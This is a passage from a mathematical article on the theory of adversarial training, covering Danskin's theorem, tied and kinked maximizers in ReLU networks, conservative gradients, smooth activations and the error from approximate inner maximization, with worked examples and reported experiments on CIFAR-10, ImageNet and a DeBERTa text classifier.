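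Latorre and colleagues first compared DDi with PGD on a small synthetic problem and found that DDi chose better directions. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10. Cevher's slides plot the comparison for a ResNet-18 over 200 passes through the data. With smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training, and its progress was more stable.

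Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch, and most image networks of this type use it together with ReLUs. Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still does better than DDi in this setting, and that current theory can't explain why. In a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher listed batch normalization, ReLUs and momentum as elements missing from the theory. Batch normalization makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the maximization no longer splits into one problem per image. Momentum adds past gradients to the current one, so the parameters don't move exactly along the computed direction, even if that direction is correct. These effects might void DDi's guarantee, but they don't explain why PGD does better, since it has no such guarantee when several perturbations are tied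 for worst.

### A trial on text classifiers

Raina and colleagues, again including Cevher, later tried DDi on text. They trained the language model DeBERTa to separate positive from negative film reviews and attacked it by changing words or characters. Searching for the worst word substitutions at every training step would have been too slow, so their version of DDi runs PGD on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model.

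In the first results, DDi raised accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words, from 20.42% with ordinary training to 61.07%. However, the DDi model was also extremely confident, giving its chosen label an average probability of 99.91% even on adversarial examples, compared with 86.04% for the ordinary model. This confidence interferes with the attack, which tries changes to the text and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct label. When that probability hardly moves from 100%, the attack has little to guide its search.

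To remove this obstacle, the researchers divided the model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This makes the model less confident but never changes which label it chooses. They searched for adversarial examples on the adjusted model and tested them on the original one. The table shows accuracy in percent on film reviews.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | PWWS after adjustment |
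|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 20.42 | |
| Ordinary, scores inflated at test time | 88.96 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| Ordinary, normalized gradients | 88.56 | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| PGD | 88.24 | 26.70 | |
| PGD, normalized gradients | 88.59 | 64.45 | 25.20 |
| DDi | 87.90 | 61.07 | 23.08 |

The model in the second row is the ordinary model with its scores multiplied by a constant. It chooses the same label as before for every text, so its apparent gain of almost 39 points can't be real robustness. Nearly all of DDi's gain also disappears after the adjustment.

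Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the fourth step of DDi, which scales every update to length 1. When they removed this normalization, confidence on adversarial examples fell to 86.16%, about the same as with ordinary training. Adding normalization to ordinary training produced the same overconfidence. This is probably because normalized steps stay the same length and keep pushing the scores apart, even as the model becomes surer of the right answers. Without normalization, training would slow at that point because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks.

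After the adjustment, PGD with normalized gradients beat DDi under three of the four attacks. The differences are only two or three points, similar in size to the reported uncertainties. The trial is also an indirect test of DDi's main claim, since the adversary in training perturbed embeddings and the attacks changed the text. The researchers did not measure whether DDi lowered its own worst-case loss more reliably than PGD. The trial does show that normalization can change a model a great deal without improving the step direction. Step length could also explain part of the faster start on CIFAR-10, unless the PGD runs there used normalized steps too.

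### How common ties are

One defense of Corollary A.2 is that ties are rare. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, φ is differentiable at almost every θ by Rademacher's theorem, and ties cannot occur where φ is differentiable. The corollary is therefore true except on a set of parameters with zero volume. Mądry and colleagues used a similar argument to dismiss the kinks inside the network, but they overlooked ties in their proof.

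Training moves θ toward a minimum, and a minimum can lie exactly at a tie, as it does for the missile defender. So although the set of ties has zero volume, we can't dismiss ties as we could if θ were a random point. At a minimum of the average loss ρ, no direction has a negative slope, so either the gradient of ρ is zero or at least one image has tied maximizers. The gradient can be zero without a tie because the gradients for different images can cancel.

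An algorithm can also run into a tie long before it reaches a minimum. Start the two-parameter example at θ = (1, 0.01), where δ = 1 is the only maximizer and the gradient is (1, 2). The best possible step along this line has size 0.005 and leads to (0.995, 0), which is exactly a tie. A method that always took the best step would then be stuck if the adversary returned 1 or −1 again, even though lowering θ₁ would still reduce the loss. Adversarial training normally uses preset step sizes, so it rarely hits a tie exactly. It can easily come close to one, though, and then only short steps descend:

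| Step size | Worst-case loss after one step from (1, 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.020 |
| 0.001 | 1.015 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.0133 | 1.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.280 |

The loss rises once the step exceeds about 0.013. More generally, a step of size t raises the loss in this example whenever |θ₂| is below 3t/4. With t = 0.1, this is the band where θ₂ lies between −0.075 and 0.075, which has positive volume.

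Near a tie, whether a gradient step lowers the worst-case loss depends on how close the rival perturbation's loss is and which way its gradient points. Let a be the gradient at the current worst perturbation and b the gradient at a rival whose loss is lower by Δ. A step of size t against a changes the rival's loss by about −t · aᵀb. If aᵀb is negative, the rival's loss rises, and it exceeds the old worst case once t is larger than Δ/|aᵀb|. At (1, 0.01), the rival δ = −1 has a loss of 0.98, so Δ = 0.04, and aᵀb = 1 − 4 = −3, so the threshold is 0.04/3 ≈ 0.0133. If aᵀb is positive, the step lowers the rival's loss too, so the near-tie does not prevent descent.

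There is good evidence that image networks have different perturbations nearly tied for the highest loss. The local maxima that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD have similar losses, although they are about as far apart as random points in the box and the angles between them are close to 90 degrees. In his talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher showed a similar result and concluded that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. However, both experiments compared only the perturbations and their losses. They did not measure the angles between the parameter gradients, which determine whether a near-tie matters. Two very different perturbations of an image may well produce similar parameter gradients.

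### What averaging over images does

Training updates the parameters with an average over many images, which can weaken the effect of a tie on any one of them. Let vᵢ be the gradient at the maximizer that the adversary returned for image i, and let h be the average of all the vᵢ. From Danskin's formula, the slope of the average loss along −h is

ρ′(θ; −h) = −‖h‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ [hᵀvᵢ − min over δ in δᵢ\*(θ) of hᵀ∇_θ gᵢ(θ, δ)].

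The bracket is never negative, and it is zero for an image without a tie. The step descends as long as the average of the brackets is smaller than ‖h‖².

Suppose the first of N images has loss θ₁ + 2δθ₂ and each of the others has loss θ₁. If the adversary returns δ = 1 for the first image at (1, 0), the slope along −h is −1 + 4/N². This slope is 3 when N = 1, 0 when N = 2 and negative when N ≥ 3.

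Averaging over a batch can help even if every image has the same tie. Suppose each image has the loss θ₁ + 2δθ₂, and the adversary picks δ = 1 or −1 at random for each. If m is the average of these choices, the slope along −h is −1 + 4|m|, which is negative when |m| < 1/4. In a batch of 128 images, m is usually within 0.09 of zero, and the chance that |m| reaches 1/4 is below 1%. Averaging then has much the same effect as step 3 of DDi, without extra computation. Real images won't have identical ties and independent perturbations, but this may be part of why PGD training works as well as it does.

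The protection may weaken as training nears a minimum of ρ, because the average gradient can become small while the gradients on individual images remain large. Ties should therefore do the most harm late in training, so it is slightly puzzling that DDi's advantage on CIFAR-10 appeared early.

### Progress without descent

A step that raises the loss need not be a bad step. To give the example a minimum, replace θ₁ by |θ₁|, which is the same as giving the adversary a second number to choose between −1 and 1:

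φ(θ) = |θ₁| + 2|θ₂|.

If gradient descent starts at (1, 0) with step size 0.1 and the adversary returns the maximizer with gradient (1, 2), the first step leads to (0.9, −0.2) and raises the loss from 1 to 1.3. The gradient there is (1, −2), so the second step leads to (0.8, 0) and lowers the loss to 0.8. If the adversary always breaks ties the same way, the loss rises on every odd step, falls by more on every even step, and reaches its minimum at (0, 0) after ten steps.

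Even the first step made progress of a kind, since it reduced the squared distance to the minimum from 1 to 0.85. This happens in every convex problem if the step is short enough. When g is convex in θ, the gradient v at any maximizer is a subgradient of φ. If θ° is a minimizer, it follows that

‖θ − tv − θ°‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ°‖² − 2t(φ(θ) − φ(θ°)) + t²‖v‖².

The new point is closer to θ° whenever t is less than 2(φ(θ) − φ(θ°))/‖v‖², which is 0.4 at (1, 0).

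As the loss approaches its minimum, this limit shrinks, so the steps must shrink too. With a constant step of 0.1, the parameters would leave (0, 0) again if the adversary returned the gradient (1, 2) there, and the loss would jump to 0.5. Suppose instead that the step sizes tend to zero but have an infinite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and that the subgradients stay bounded. If the loss stayed at least c above its minimum, then from some point on every step of size t would reduce the squared distance to a minimizer by at least tc. The total reduction would be infinite, which is impossible. The lowest loss found so far must therefore approach the minimum, whichever maximizers the adversary returns. The method therefore does not need Corollary A.2 for convex problems, but the inequality relies on convexity, so this argument does not apply to deep networks.

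The back-and-forth movement around a tie also affects the training loss, which drops quickly when the step size is cut. In the original example, with loss θ₁ + 2|θ₂|, steps of size t near the tie make θ₂ alternate between two values on opposite sides of zero. The term 2|θ₂| then averages 2t, so cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the average loss by 0.18 almost at once.

Mądry and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on CIFAR-10. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily and dropped sharply each time they reduced the learning rate. Ordinary training on small batches can produce the same drops, because shorter steps also reduce the noise from sampling, so we can't tell from the curves how much of the effect comes from ties. Still, the loss at the perturbations PGD found kept falling over the run as a whole, even if some individual steps raised it. Cevher likewise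 concedes in his slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

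## ReLU networks and the differentiability condition

ReLUs and max-pooling both break the condition in Danskin's theorem that the θ-gradient of the loss g(θ, δ) be continuous in θ and δ jointly. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, shows this with a single ReLU unit. Let the loss be ½(max(0, wx + b) − y)², with x = y = 1. The gradient in (w, b) is (0, 0) when w + b is slightly negative, because the unit is off, and close to (−1, −1) when w + b is slightly positive. This jump doesn't shrink as the two parameter vectors get closer, and at w + b = 0 the loss has no gradient. Max-pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with the largest of them, has a similar kink wherever the two largest values in a block are equal.

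### The measure-zero reply

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged the problem and replied briefly that the points where the gradient is discontinuous have measure zero (zero volume), so training will never encounter them. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) also acknowledges that the theorem's exact assumptions fail, but relies instead on proofs that the loss of a very large network is semi-smooth, meaning it approximately satisfies the inequalities that hold for smooth functions.

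Two theorems in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) support the measure-zero reply for ordinary training. They apply to networks built from ReLUs and standard smooth functions. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in practice, needs a value for the derivative of a ReLU at zero, and the common software libraries use 0. The first theorem is that backpropagation returns the true gradient for almost every θ, whatever that value is. The second is that if the starting parameters and the step size are random, then with probability 1 the value never affects training.

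Both theorems assume exact arithmetic. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on MNIST from the same start and with the same batches, setting the derivative at zero to 0 in one copy and to 1 in the other. The parameters were identical until step 65, when the input to one ReLU came out as exactly zero, and from then on they drifted apart. The cause was rounding, since the run used 32-bit numbers, and with 64-bit numbers the two copies never separated. For a smaller network with 1,000 random settings of the weights, the researchers measured how often the choice changed a gradient:

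| Precision | Weight settings with at least one affected batch | Affected batches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary training can therefore hit kinks, but rarely does. Kinks also seem to do little harm when the derivative there is set to 0, the default, since that choice gave the best test accuracy and batch normalization removed most of the effect of other choices.

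### A maximizer on the kink

These results concern inputs that do not depend on θ. For a fixed δ, the parameters that put g on a kink are negligible. In adversarial training, however, the adversary chooses δ after seeing θ, and the choice may land on a kink every time. For example, let u = θ − δ, with δ between −1 and 1, and let

g(θ, δ) = u − 2 · max(0, u) = −|θ − δ|.

For a fixed δ, the only non-differentiable point is the kink at θ = δ. But for every θ between −1 and 1, the adversary's best choice is δ = θ, which is on the kink. In the (θ, δ) plane, the kinks form a diagonal line with zero area, and the maximizer moves along this line as θ changes.

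The worst-case loss φ(θ) is 0 throughout this range, so its gradient is 0. If the derivative of the ReLU at zero is set to 0, automatic differentiation returns 1, because only the first u in the formula contributes. The same mismatch occurs with cross-entropy if the expression above is the score of a two-class network and the correct label is −1. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−|θ − δ|)). Its worst case is constant at 0.693, so the true gradient is 0, but the computed gradient is 1/2.

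The error can also reverse the direction of training. If we subtract θ/2 from g, then φ(θ) = −θ/2 between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss now falls as θ increases, but the computed gradient at the maximizer is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the training loop decreases θ. From θ = 0, a step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ to −0.05 and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.025. Each θ has a single maximizer, so there is no tie, and φ is smooth. The example also shows that the gap in the 2015 proof by Huang and colleagues was real.

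PGD would rarely land exactly on the kink. Its steps would carry δ back and forth across θ, so it would return a point slightly to one side, where the computed gradient is −3/2 if δ is below θ and 1/2 if δ is above it. Neither equals the true slope of −1/2, and the second has the wrong sign. If PGD stopped on each side equally often, the gradients would average to −1/2, so random starting points could correct the error over many steps.

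### Corners and kinks

How much this matters depends on where the worst perturbations of a real network lie, and the structure of a ReLU network narrows down the possibilities. Fix θ and divide the box S into regions according to which ReLUs are on and which value wins in each max-pooling block. Within a region the network's scores are linear functions of δ, plus constants. The cross-entropy loss is

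log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_y),

where zⱼ is the score of class j and y is the correct class. This is a convex function of the scores, so it is convex in δ on each region. Each region, including its boundary, is bounded by flat faces, and a convex function on such a set reaches its maximum at a vertex. There are finitely many regions, so some vertex of some region is a worst perturbation for the whole box.

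In d dimensions, a vertex is a point where d independent boundaries meet. Each boundary is either a kink or a face of the box, where one coordinate of δ equals ε or −ε. If all d are faces, the vertex is a corner of the box. Otherwise, it lies on at least as many kinks as it has coordinates strictly between −ε and ε.

The measure-zero reply is valid for corners. A box has finitely many corners (2^d), and at each one the loss is differentiable in θ except on a set of parameters of measure zero. A finite union of such sets also has measure zero, so for almost every θ, the loss is differentiable in θ at every corner. The reply fails only if the maximizer lies on a kink that moves with θ, as in the example.

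The loss can have its maximum at a kink only if it rises towards the kink from both sides. The slope of a ReLU increases at its kink, so a maximum there requires the unit's output to lower the loss. If the unit raises the loss when it turns on, the loss bends upward at the kink, and the adversary can increase the loss by moving away from the kink.

Published evidence mostly suggests that successful attacks lie at corners of the ℓ∞ ball. *Square Attack* (2019), which describes a random-search attack, reports that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have every component at ε or −ε, except where pixel limits prevent it. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) considers only corners, on the grounds that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is convex along the segments between the local maxima that PGD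 reaches, which suggests that downward bends are weak there.

The distances between these nearly perpendicular maxima fit less well with maxima at corners of the box. Two perpendicular perturbations at corners would be √3, or about 1.7, times as far apart as random points in the box, but the measured distances were close to those between random points. Many coordinates were therefore probably not at ±ε, though kinks need not be the reason. Training had left only three of the 32 filters in the MNIST network's first layer in use, and each had become a threshold that ignores sufficiently dark pixels. The gradient at such a pixel is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel at its random starting value.

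None of this shows how often the true maximizer lies on a kink. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and a vertex with 3,071 of them at ±ε would still lie on a kink. PGD's sign steps also push coordinates towards the faces, so the points it returns may look more like corners than the true maximizers do. A direct count would require exact maximizers, which take too much computation to find for large networks.

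### The Clarke subdifferential

Since g may have no gradient at the maximizer, a more general theorem needs a substitute, usually the Clarke subdifferential ∂f(θ). It is the convex hull of all limits of gradients of f along sequences of points that approach θ and at which f has a gradient. For f(θ) = |θ| at zero, the limits are −1 and 1, so ∂f(0) is the interval from −1 to 1. The definition works for any locally Lipschitz function, because such a function has a gradient almost everywhere. For convex functions, it agrees with the subdifferential defined earlier.

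Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, state a version of Danskin's theorem in these terms. With S compact and some continuity conditions,

∂φ(θ) = the convex hull of all ∂_θ g(θ, δ) with δ in δ\*(θ),

where ∂_θ means that δ stays fixed while θ varies. The formula resembles the one by Bertsekas for convex losses, but it requires g to be Clarke regular in θ instead of convex. A function is regular at θ if its directional derivative in each direction is at least as large as the slopes in that direction at nearby points, in the limit. The ReLU is regular at zero. Its negative is not, because its slope to the right of zero is −1 while the slope just to the left is 0. A network whose weights can be negative can therefore easily lose regularity.

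Without regularity, the right side still contains ∂φ(θ) but may be much larger than it. In the example with g = −|θ − δ|, differentiating in θ alone at δ = θ gives the interval [−1, 1], while φ is constant and ∂φ(θ) contains only 0. Automatic differentiation returns a point in this interval that depends on the value chosen for the ReLU's derivative at zero. A value of 1/2 would give the correct answer here, but no single value is correct for every network.

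The existence of ordinary directional derivatives does not solve the problem by itself either. *MMA Training* (2018) points out that the output of a ReLU network is a piecewise polynomial function of θ with finitely many pieces, so it has a directional derivative in every direction. The paper then applies a version of Danskin's theorem by Yu that works with such derivatives. In the example, however, g at δ = θ has directional derivative −1 both to the left and to the right, while φ has directional derivative 0.

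### A subgradient in both variables

Pauwels (2023), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, a paper first posted in 2021, replaces the formula with one that varies θ and δ together. Let ∂g(θ, δ) be the Clarke subdifferential of g as a function of both variables. Each element has a part for θ and a part for δ. Pauwels keeps only elements of the form (u, 0), whose δ part is zero, and uses the set

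D(θ) = the convex hull of all u such that (u, 0) is in ∂g(θ, δ) for some δ in δ\*(θ).

In the example, ∂g at δ = θ is the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Its only element with a zero second component is (0, 0), so D(θ) contains only 0, which is correct. Automatic differentiation returns (1, −1), and the loop keeps the 1 without checking that the second component is zero.

Pauwels lets δ range over the whole space, so restricting it to the box S takes a small adjustment. One can subtract from g a penalty of K times the distance from δ to S, with K larger than the steepest slope of g in δ, so that the maximum never lies outside the box. At a corner where g is differentiable, this penalty can cancel the δ part of the gradient without changing the θ part. D(θ) then contains the ordinary gradient ∇_θ g, which the training loop computes.

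The set D(θ) always contains ∂φ(θ), but it can be too large. In a simplified version of an example by Pauwels, g(θ, δ) = −δ|θ|, with δ between 0 and 1. The worst-case loss is 0 for every θ. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximizer, and D(0) is the interval from −1 to 1. At every other θ, the only maximizer is δ = 0, and D(θ) contains only 0. The formula therefore gives superfluous values only at θ = 0, whereas differentiating −|θ − δ| in θ alone gives them across an interval.

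### Conservative gradients

Pauwels uses the notion of a conservative gradient, which he and Jérôme Bolte had introduced, to make this difference precise. Suppose that D assigns to every θ a non-empty set of vectors, that these sets are bounded near each θ, and that limits of their elements belong to the set at the limit point. D is a conservative gradient of φ if, for every path γ(t) with t from 0 to 1 and every choice of vectors v(t) from D(γ(t)),

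φ(γ(1)) − φ(γ(0)) = ∫₀¹ γ′(t)ᵀ v(t) dt.

Integrating the vectors along any absolutely continuous path gives the change in φ, whichever vectors one chooses, as long as the choice is measurable.

For g = −δ|θ|, the set D passes this test. A path that crosses θ = 0 spends no time there, and a path that stays there has zero velocity, so the extra values at θ = 0 contribute nothing to the integral. Using the interval [−1, 1] at every θ would fail the test, because choosing the value 1 throughout gives an integral of 0.5 from θ = 0 to θ = 0.5, although φ does not change.

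Pauwels's main theorem is that D is a conservative gradient of φ if g is locally Lipschitz and definable and if maximizers exist and stay bounded near each θ. The simplest definable functions are the semialgebraic ones, whose graphs consist of finitely many pieces, each described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. ReLU networks and max-pooling are semialgebraic. Cross-entropy also uses exponentials and logarithms, which belong to a larger class of definable functions. The maximum of a definable function over δ is also definable, so φ is definable.

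The proof uses definability to control how the maximizer moves. Let θ(t) be a definable path, and choose a maximizer δ(t) at each point, also in a definable way. Such a choice can jump only finitely many times and is differentiable between jumps, except at finitely many points. Between jumps, the chain rule gives

d/dt g(θ(t), δ(t)) = θ′(t)ᵀu + δ′(t)ᵀv for every (u, v) in ∂g(θ(t), δ(t)),

for almost every t. Choosing v = 0 removes the second term, so the movement of the perturbation drops out as it did in the smooth case. The jumps do no harm, because φ is continuous and the maximizers on both sides of a jump have the same loss. A separate theorem extends the result from definable paths to all absolutely continuous ones.

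So D(θ) contains only the gradient of φ, except on a negligible set of parameters. The measure-zero reply is therefore sound when it is applied to the kinks of φ rather than those of g, and when the gradient used has a δ part of zero.

### The ridge method

The algorithm that Pauwels analyses, the ridge method, resembles adversarial training:

1. Find an exact global maximizer δₖ for the current parameters θₖ.
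2. Find a vector uₖ such that (uₖ, 0) is in ∂g(θₖ, δₖ).
3. Set θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖuₖ.

The step sizes αₖ must tend to zero and have an infinite sum. Under the conditions of the main theorem, if the parameters stay bounded, the worst-case loss φ(θₖ) converges, and 0 belongs to D(θ) at every limit point θ of the sequence.

The theorem does not require each step to lower φ, and it allows any maximizer when several are tied. It therefore extends part of the convergence argument for convex problems to deep networks. The conclusion is weaker, because 0 can belong to D(θ) at a point that is not a minimum. Pauwels adds that most runs approach points where 0 is in the smaller set ∂φ(θ), but these may still be saddle points of φ. The theorem does not estimate how many steps the method needs.

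The convex hull in the definition of D is necessary for this conclusion. In one of Pauwels's examples, g(θ, δ) = θδ − 2·| |δ| − 1 | for θ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0. The maximizers there are δ = 1 and δ = −1, and the gradients with respect to θ are 1 and −1. Zero is in the convex hull of these gradients because it is their average, but neither gradient is itself zero.

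Definability is necessary as well. Pauwels constructs a Lipschitz function for which φ(θ) = θ between 0 and 1, but 0 belongs to D(θ) at every θ in that range. The ridge method may therefore stop at any starting point, even though the loss has slope 1 everywhere. The construction starts from a unit square, replaces it with four squares a quarter as wide, and repeats this for each new square without end. The points that remain form a fractal C, arranged so that every θ between 0 and 1 has a δ with (θ, δ) in C. The function is

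g(θ, δ) = θ − 2 · (distance from (θ, δ) to C).

For each θ, the maximizers are the points of C above it, and the maximum is θ. But C is so irregular that near each of its points, the gradients of the distance to C yield every vector of length at most 1. Elements of the form (u, 0) therefore exist for every u from −1 to 3, including 0. As θ goes from 0 to 1, the maximizer moves up and down by an infinite total amount, so the chain rule no longer applies. A finite network cannot produce this function, because the network's loss is definable.

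### From the ridge method to the training loop

Adversarial training differs from the ridge method. The theorem requires an exact maximizer, but PGD returns an approximate one. Training also uses a random batch, whereas the theorem uses the average over all the data. That average fits the framework if we treat the perturbations of all N images as a single δ.

In practice, step sizes do not tend to zero. A typical schedule for ImageNet runs for 100 passes through the data and divides the learning rate by 10 after passes 30, 60 and 90. The parameters need not stay bounded either. Adversarial logistic regression, for instance, has no weights that minimize the loss if a linear classifier can separate the two classes by a gap wider than 2ε.

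The joint subgradient is the least familiar of these requirements. Pauwels notes that the theorem still holds when the sets come from automatic differentiation instead of Clarke's definition. Even then, the method needs an element whose δ part is zero, but ordinary code returns one fixed element. At a corner where g is differentiable, the code's θ gradient is correct. At a kink, one would have to combine gradients from both sides. In the example, equal weights on (−1, 1) and (1, −1) give (0, 0). In a deep network, many kinks may meet at the maximizer, and the code would first have to find them.

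### Smooth activations

Another remedy is to remove the kinks from the network. A smooth substitute for the ReLU is parametric softplus,

(1/a) · log(1 + exp(az)),

which approaches max(0, z) as a grows. It repairs the earlier example. If it replaces the ReLU in g = u − 2 · max(0, u), the derivative in u becomes 1 − 2/(1 + exp(−au)). The maximizer is still at u = 0, where this derivative is 0, and the loop now computes the correct gradient.

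Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested smoothing on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They trained with one-step PGD and ε = 4, on the 0-to-255 scale, and measured robustness as accuracy under 200 steps of PGD. At first they kept ReLUs in the network and used softplus with a = 10 only when computing gradients. They could then smooth the gradients for the attack and for the parameter update separately:

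| Smoothed gradients | Clean accuracy (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Attack only | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Parameter update only | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Smoothing the parameter update helped more than smoothing the attack and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. Training for twice as long lowered the loss to 2.62 but reduced robustness by 1.8 points, so faster progress alone does not explain the gain. Using softplus in the network itself raised robustness to 38.7%. SiLU, another smooth function, raised it to 42.3%, with clean accuracy of 69.7%. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites a later study that also found smooth activations more robust than ReLUs.

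These gains do not show that maximizers lie on kinks, because smoothing changes the gradient throughout a band around zero. With a = 10, for example, the derivative of softplus at z = 0.1 is 0.73, while the ReLU's is 1. Smoothness also cannot be the only cause of the gains, since softplus and SiLU are both smooth but differ in robustness by 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues left ResNet's single max-pooling layer in place, so even their smooth networks do not strictly meet Danskin's conditions.

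Smoothing also has a theoretical drawback. The slope of softplus can change at a rate of up to a/4. Katende proves that the bound on how fast the gradient of the loss changes must grow without limit for any smooth functions that approach the ReLU. A guarantee that depends on this bound therefore becomes useless as the approximation improves.

### Kinks that smoothing leaves in place

Even if g is smooth, the worst-case loss can have kinks at ties. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with the loss log(1 + exp(θx)) at x = 1. If the adversary can move x by up to ε, the worst-case loss is

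φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)).

At θ = 0, its slope jumps by ε, from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right. For ε = 0.6, the two slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. For ε = 1.2, they are −0.1 and 1.1, so the kink is the minimum, where the classifier's output does not depend on its input.

Liu and colleagues prove a general bound for smooth losses. Suppose that the parameter gradient of g changes at a rate of at most A as θ changes and at most B as the input changes. Then the gradients of the worst-case loss at θ₁ and θ₂ differ by at most

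A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB.

The second term does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ approach each other, so the bound allows jumps that grow with ε. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels. Where the kinks occur depends on the perturbation set. In linear regression, according to *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022), an ℓ1 limit produces kinks where weights have equal absolute values, while an ℓ2 limit produces one only where all the weights are zero.

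Smooth activations do restrict the shape of these kinks. If the gradient of g in θ changes at a rate of at most A, then g(θ, δ) + (A/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for every δ. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ(θ) + (A/2)‖θ‖² is convex too, which makes φ weakly convex. A weakly convex function can have upward kinks, like |θ|, but not downward ones, like −|θ|. The gradient of g in θ, taken with δ held fixed at any maximizer, then belongs to ∂φ(θ).

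Many convergence proofs for min-max problems rely on weak convexity. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, use it for losses that are smooth in both variables and concave in δ. Their method needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/τ³ to make the gradient of a smoothed version of φ smaller than a tolerance τ. They also prove that no method in a broad class can improve on this rate.

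Shi and Luo (2026) point out in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that ReLU networks need not be weakly convex. Their methods require neither smoothness nor weak convexity, and they use only values of the loss, not its gradients. Finding a point with a small Clarke subgradient is computationally intractable in general, so Shi and Luo use a weaker condition due to Goldstein, which requires that some weighted average of the subgradients from all points within a small distance of θ be small.

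However, the bound on the number of evaluations is very large. For the version that targets φ directly, it grows as 1/τ⁸ and as the number of parameters to the power 11/2, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the bound by about 45. The results in both 2026 papers also require the loss to be concave in δ, but the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is convex in δ on every linear region.

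## The error from approximate inner maximizers

Danskin's theorem uses the parameter gradient at a perturbation that exactly maximizes the loss, but PGD stops after a fixed number of steps, usually at a perturbation whose loss is below the maximum. For this reason, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, conclude that the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had acknowledged the same problem.

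Exact maximization is intractable in general. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, show that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all of them unless P = NP. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, under the same condition, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the ℓ1 size of the smallest harmful perturbation to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. These are worst-case results and reveal little about typical networks. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports that the default iteration limits of two standard attacks stopped most runs too early on samples of 88 CIFAR-10 and 85 ImageNet images. Even limits of 500 and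 1,000 iterations may have been too low, and adversarial training often uses ten or fewer.

### Loss gap, distance and stationarity

There are three common ways to measure how inexact δ̂ is. The loss gap is

Δ = φ(θ) − g(θ, δ̂).

The distance is the length of δ̂ − δ\*, where δ\* is the nearest maximizer. Stationarity concerns the slope of the loss at δ̂. Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure it by how much the linear approximation of the loss at δ̂ could still rise within S:

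c(δ̂) = max over δ in S of (δ − δ̂)ᵀ∇_δ g(θ, δ̂).

They call this quantity FOSC, for "first-order stationary condition". For the ℓ∞ ball it has a closed form:

c(δ̂) = ε‖∇_δ g(θ, δ̂)‖₁ − δ̂ᵀ∇_δ g(θ, δ̂).

A coordinate adds nothing to FOSC if the loss is flat in that coordinate, or if the coordinate is already at the edge of the box in the direction that increases the loss. Computing FOSC takes one gradient, but the gap and the distance depend on the unknown maximum.

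For the linear classifier with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and ε = 0.1, FOSC is 0.055 at δ̂ = 0 and the gap is 0.062. At the worst corner, (−0.1, 0.1), both are zero. If the loss is concave in δ, the gap is never larger than FOSC, because a concave function lies below its tangents. The logistic loss is convex in δ, so the gap is larger than FOSC at δ̂ = 0.

Without concavity, a FOSC of zero guarantees nothing about the gap. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives the example

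g(θ, δ) = max(0, θδ)², with δ between −1 and 1.

At θ = 1 the maximizer is δ = 1, with a loss of 1. At δ = 0 the loss is 0, the lowest possible value, but its slope in δ is zero, and so is FOSC. The parameter gradient there is also zero, so training does not change θ, although the true gradient of φ is 2. The same happens at every negative δ, so PGD from a uniformly random start fails half the time.

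### A small gap with a reversed gradient

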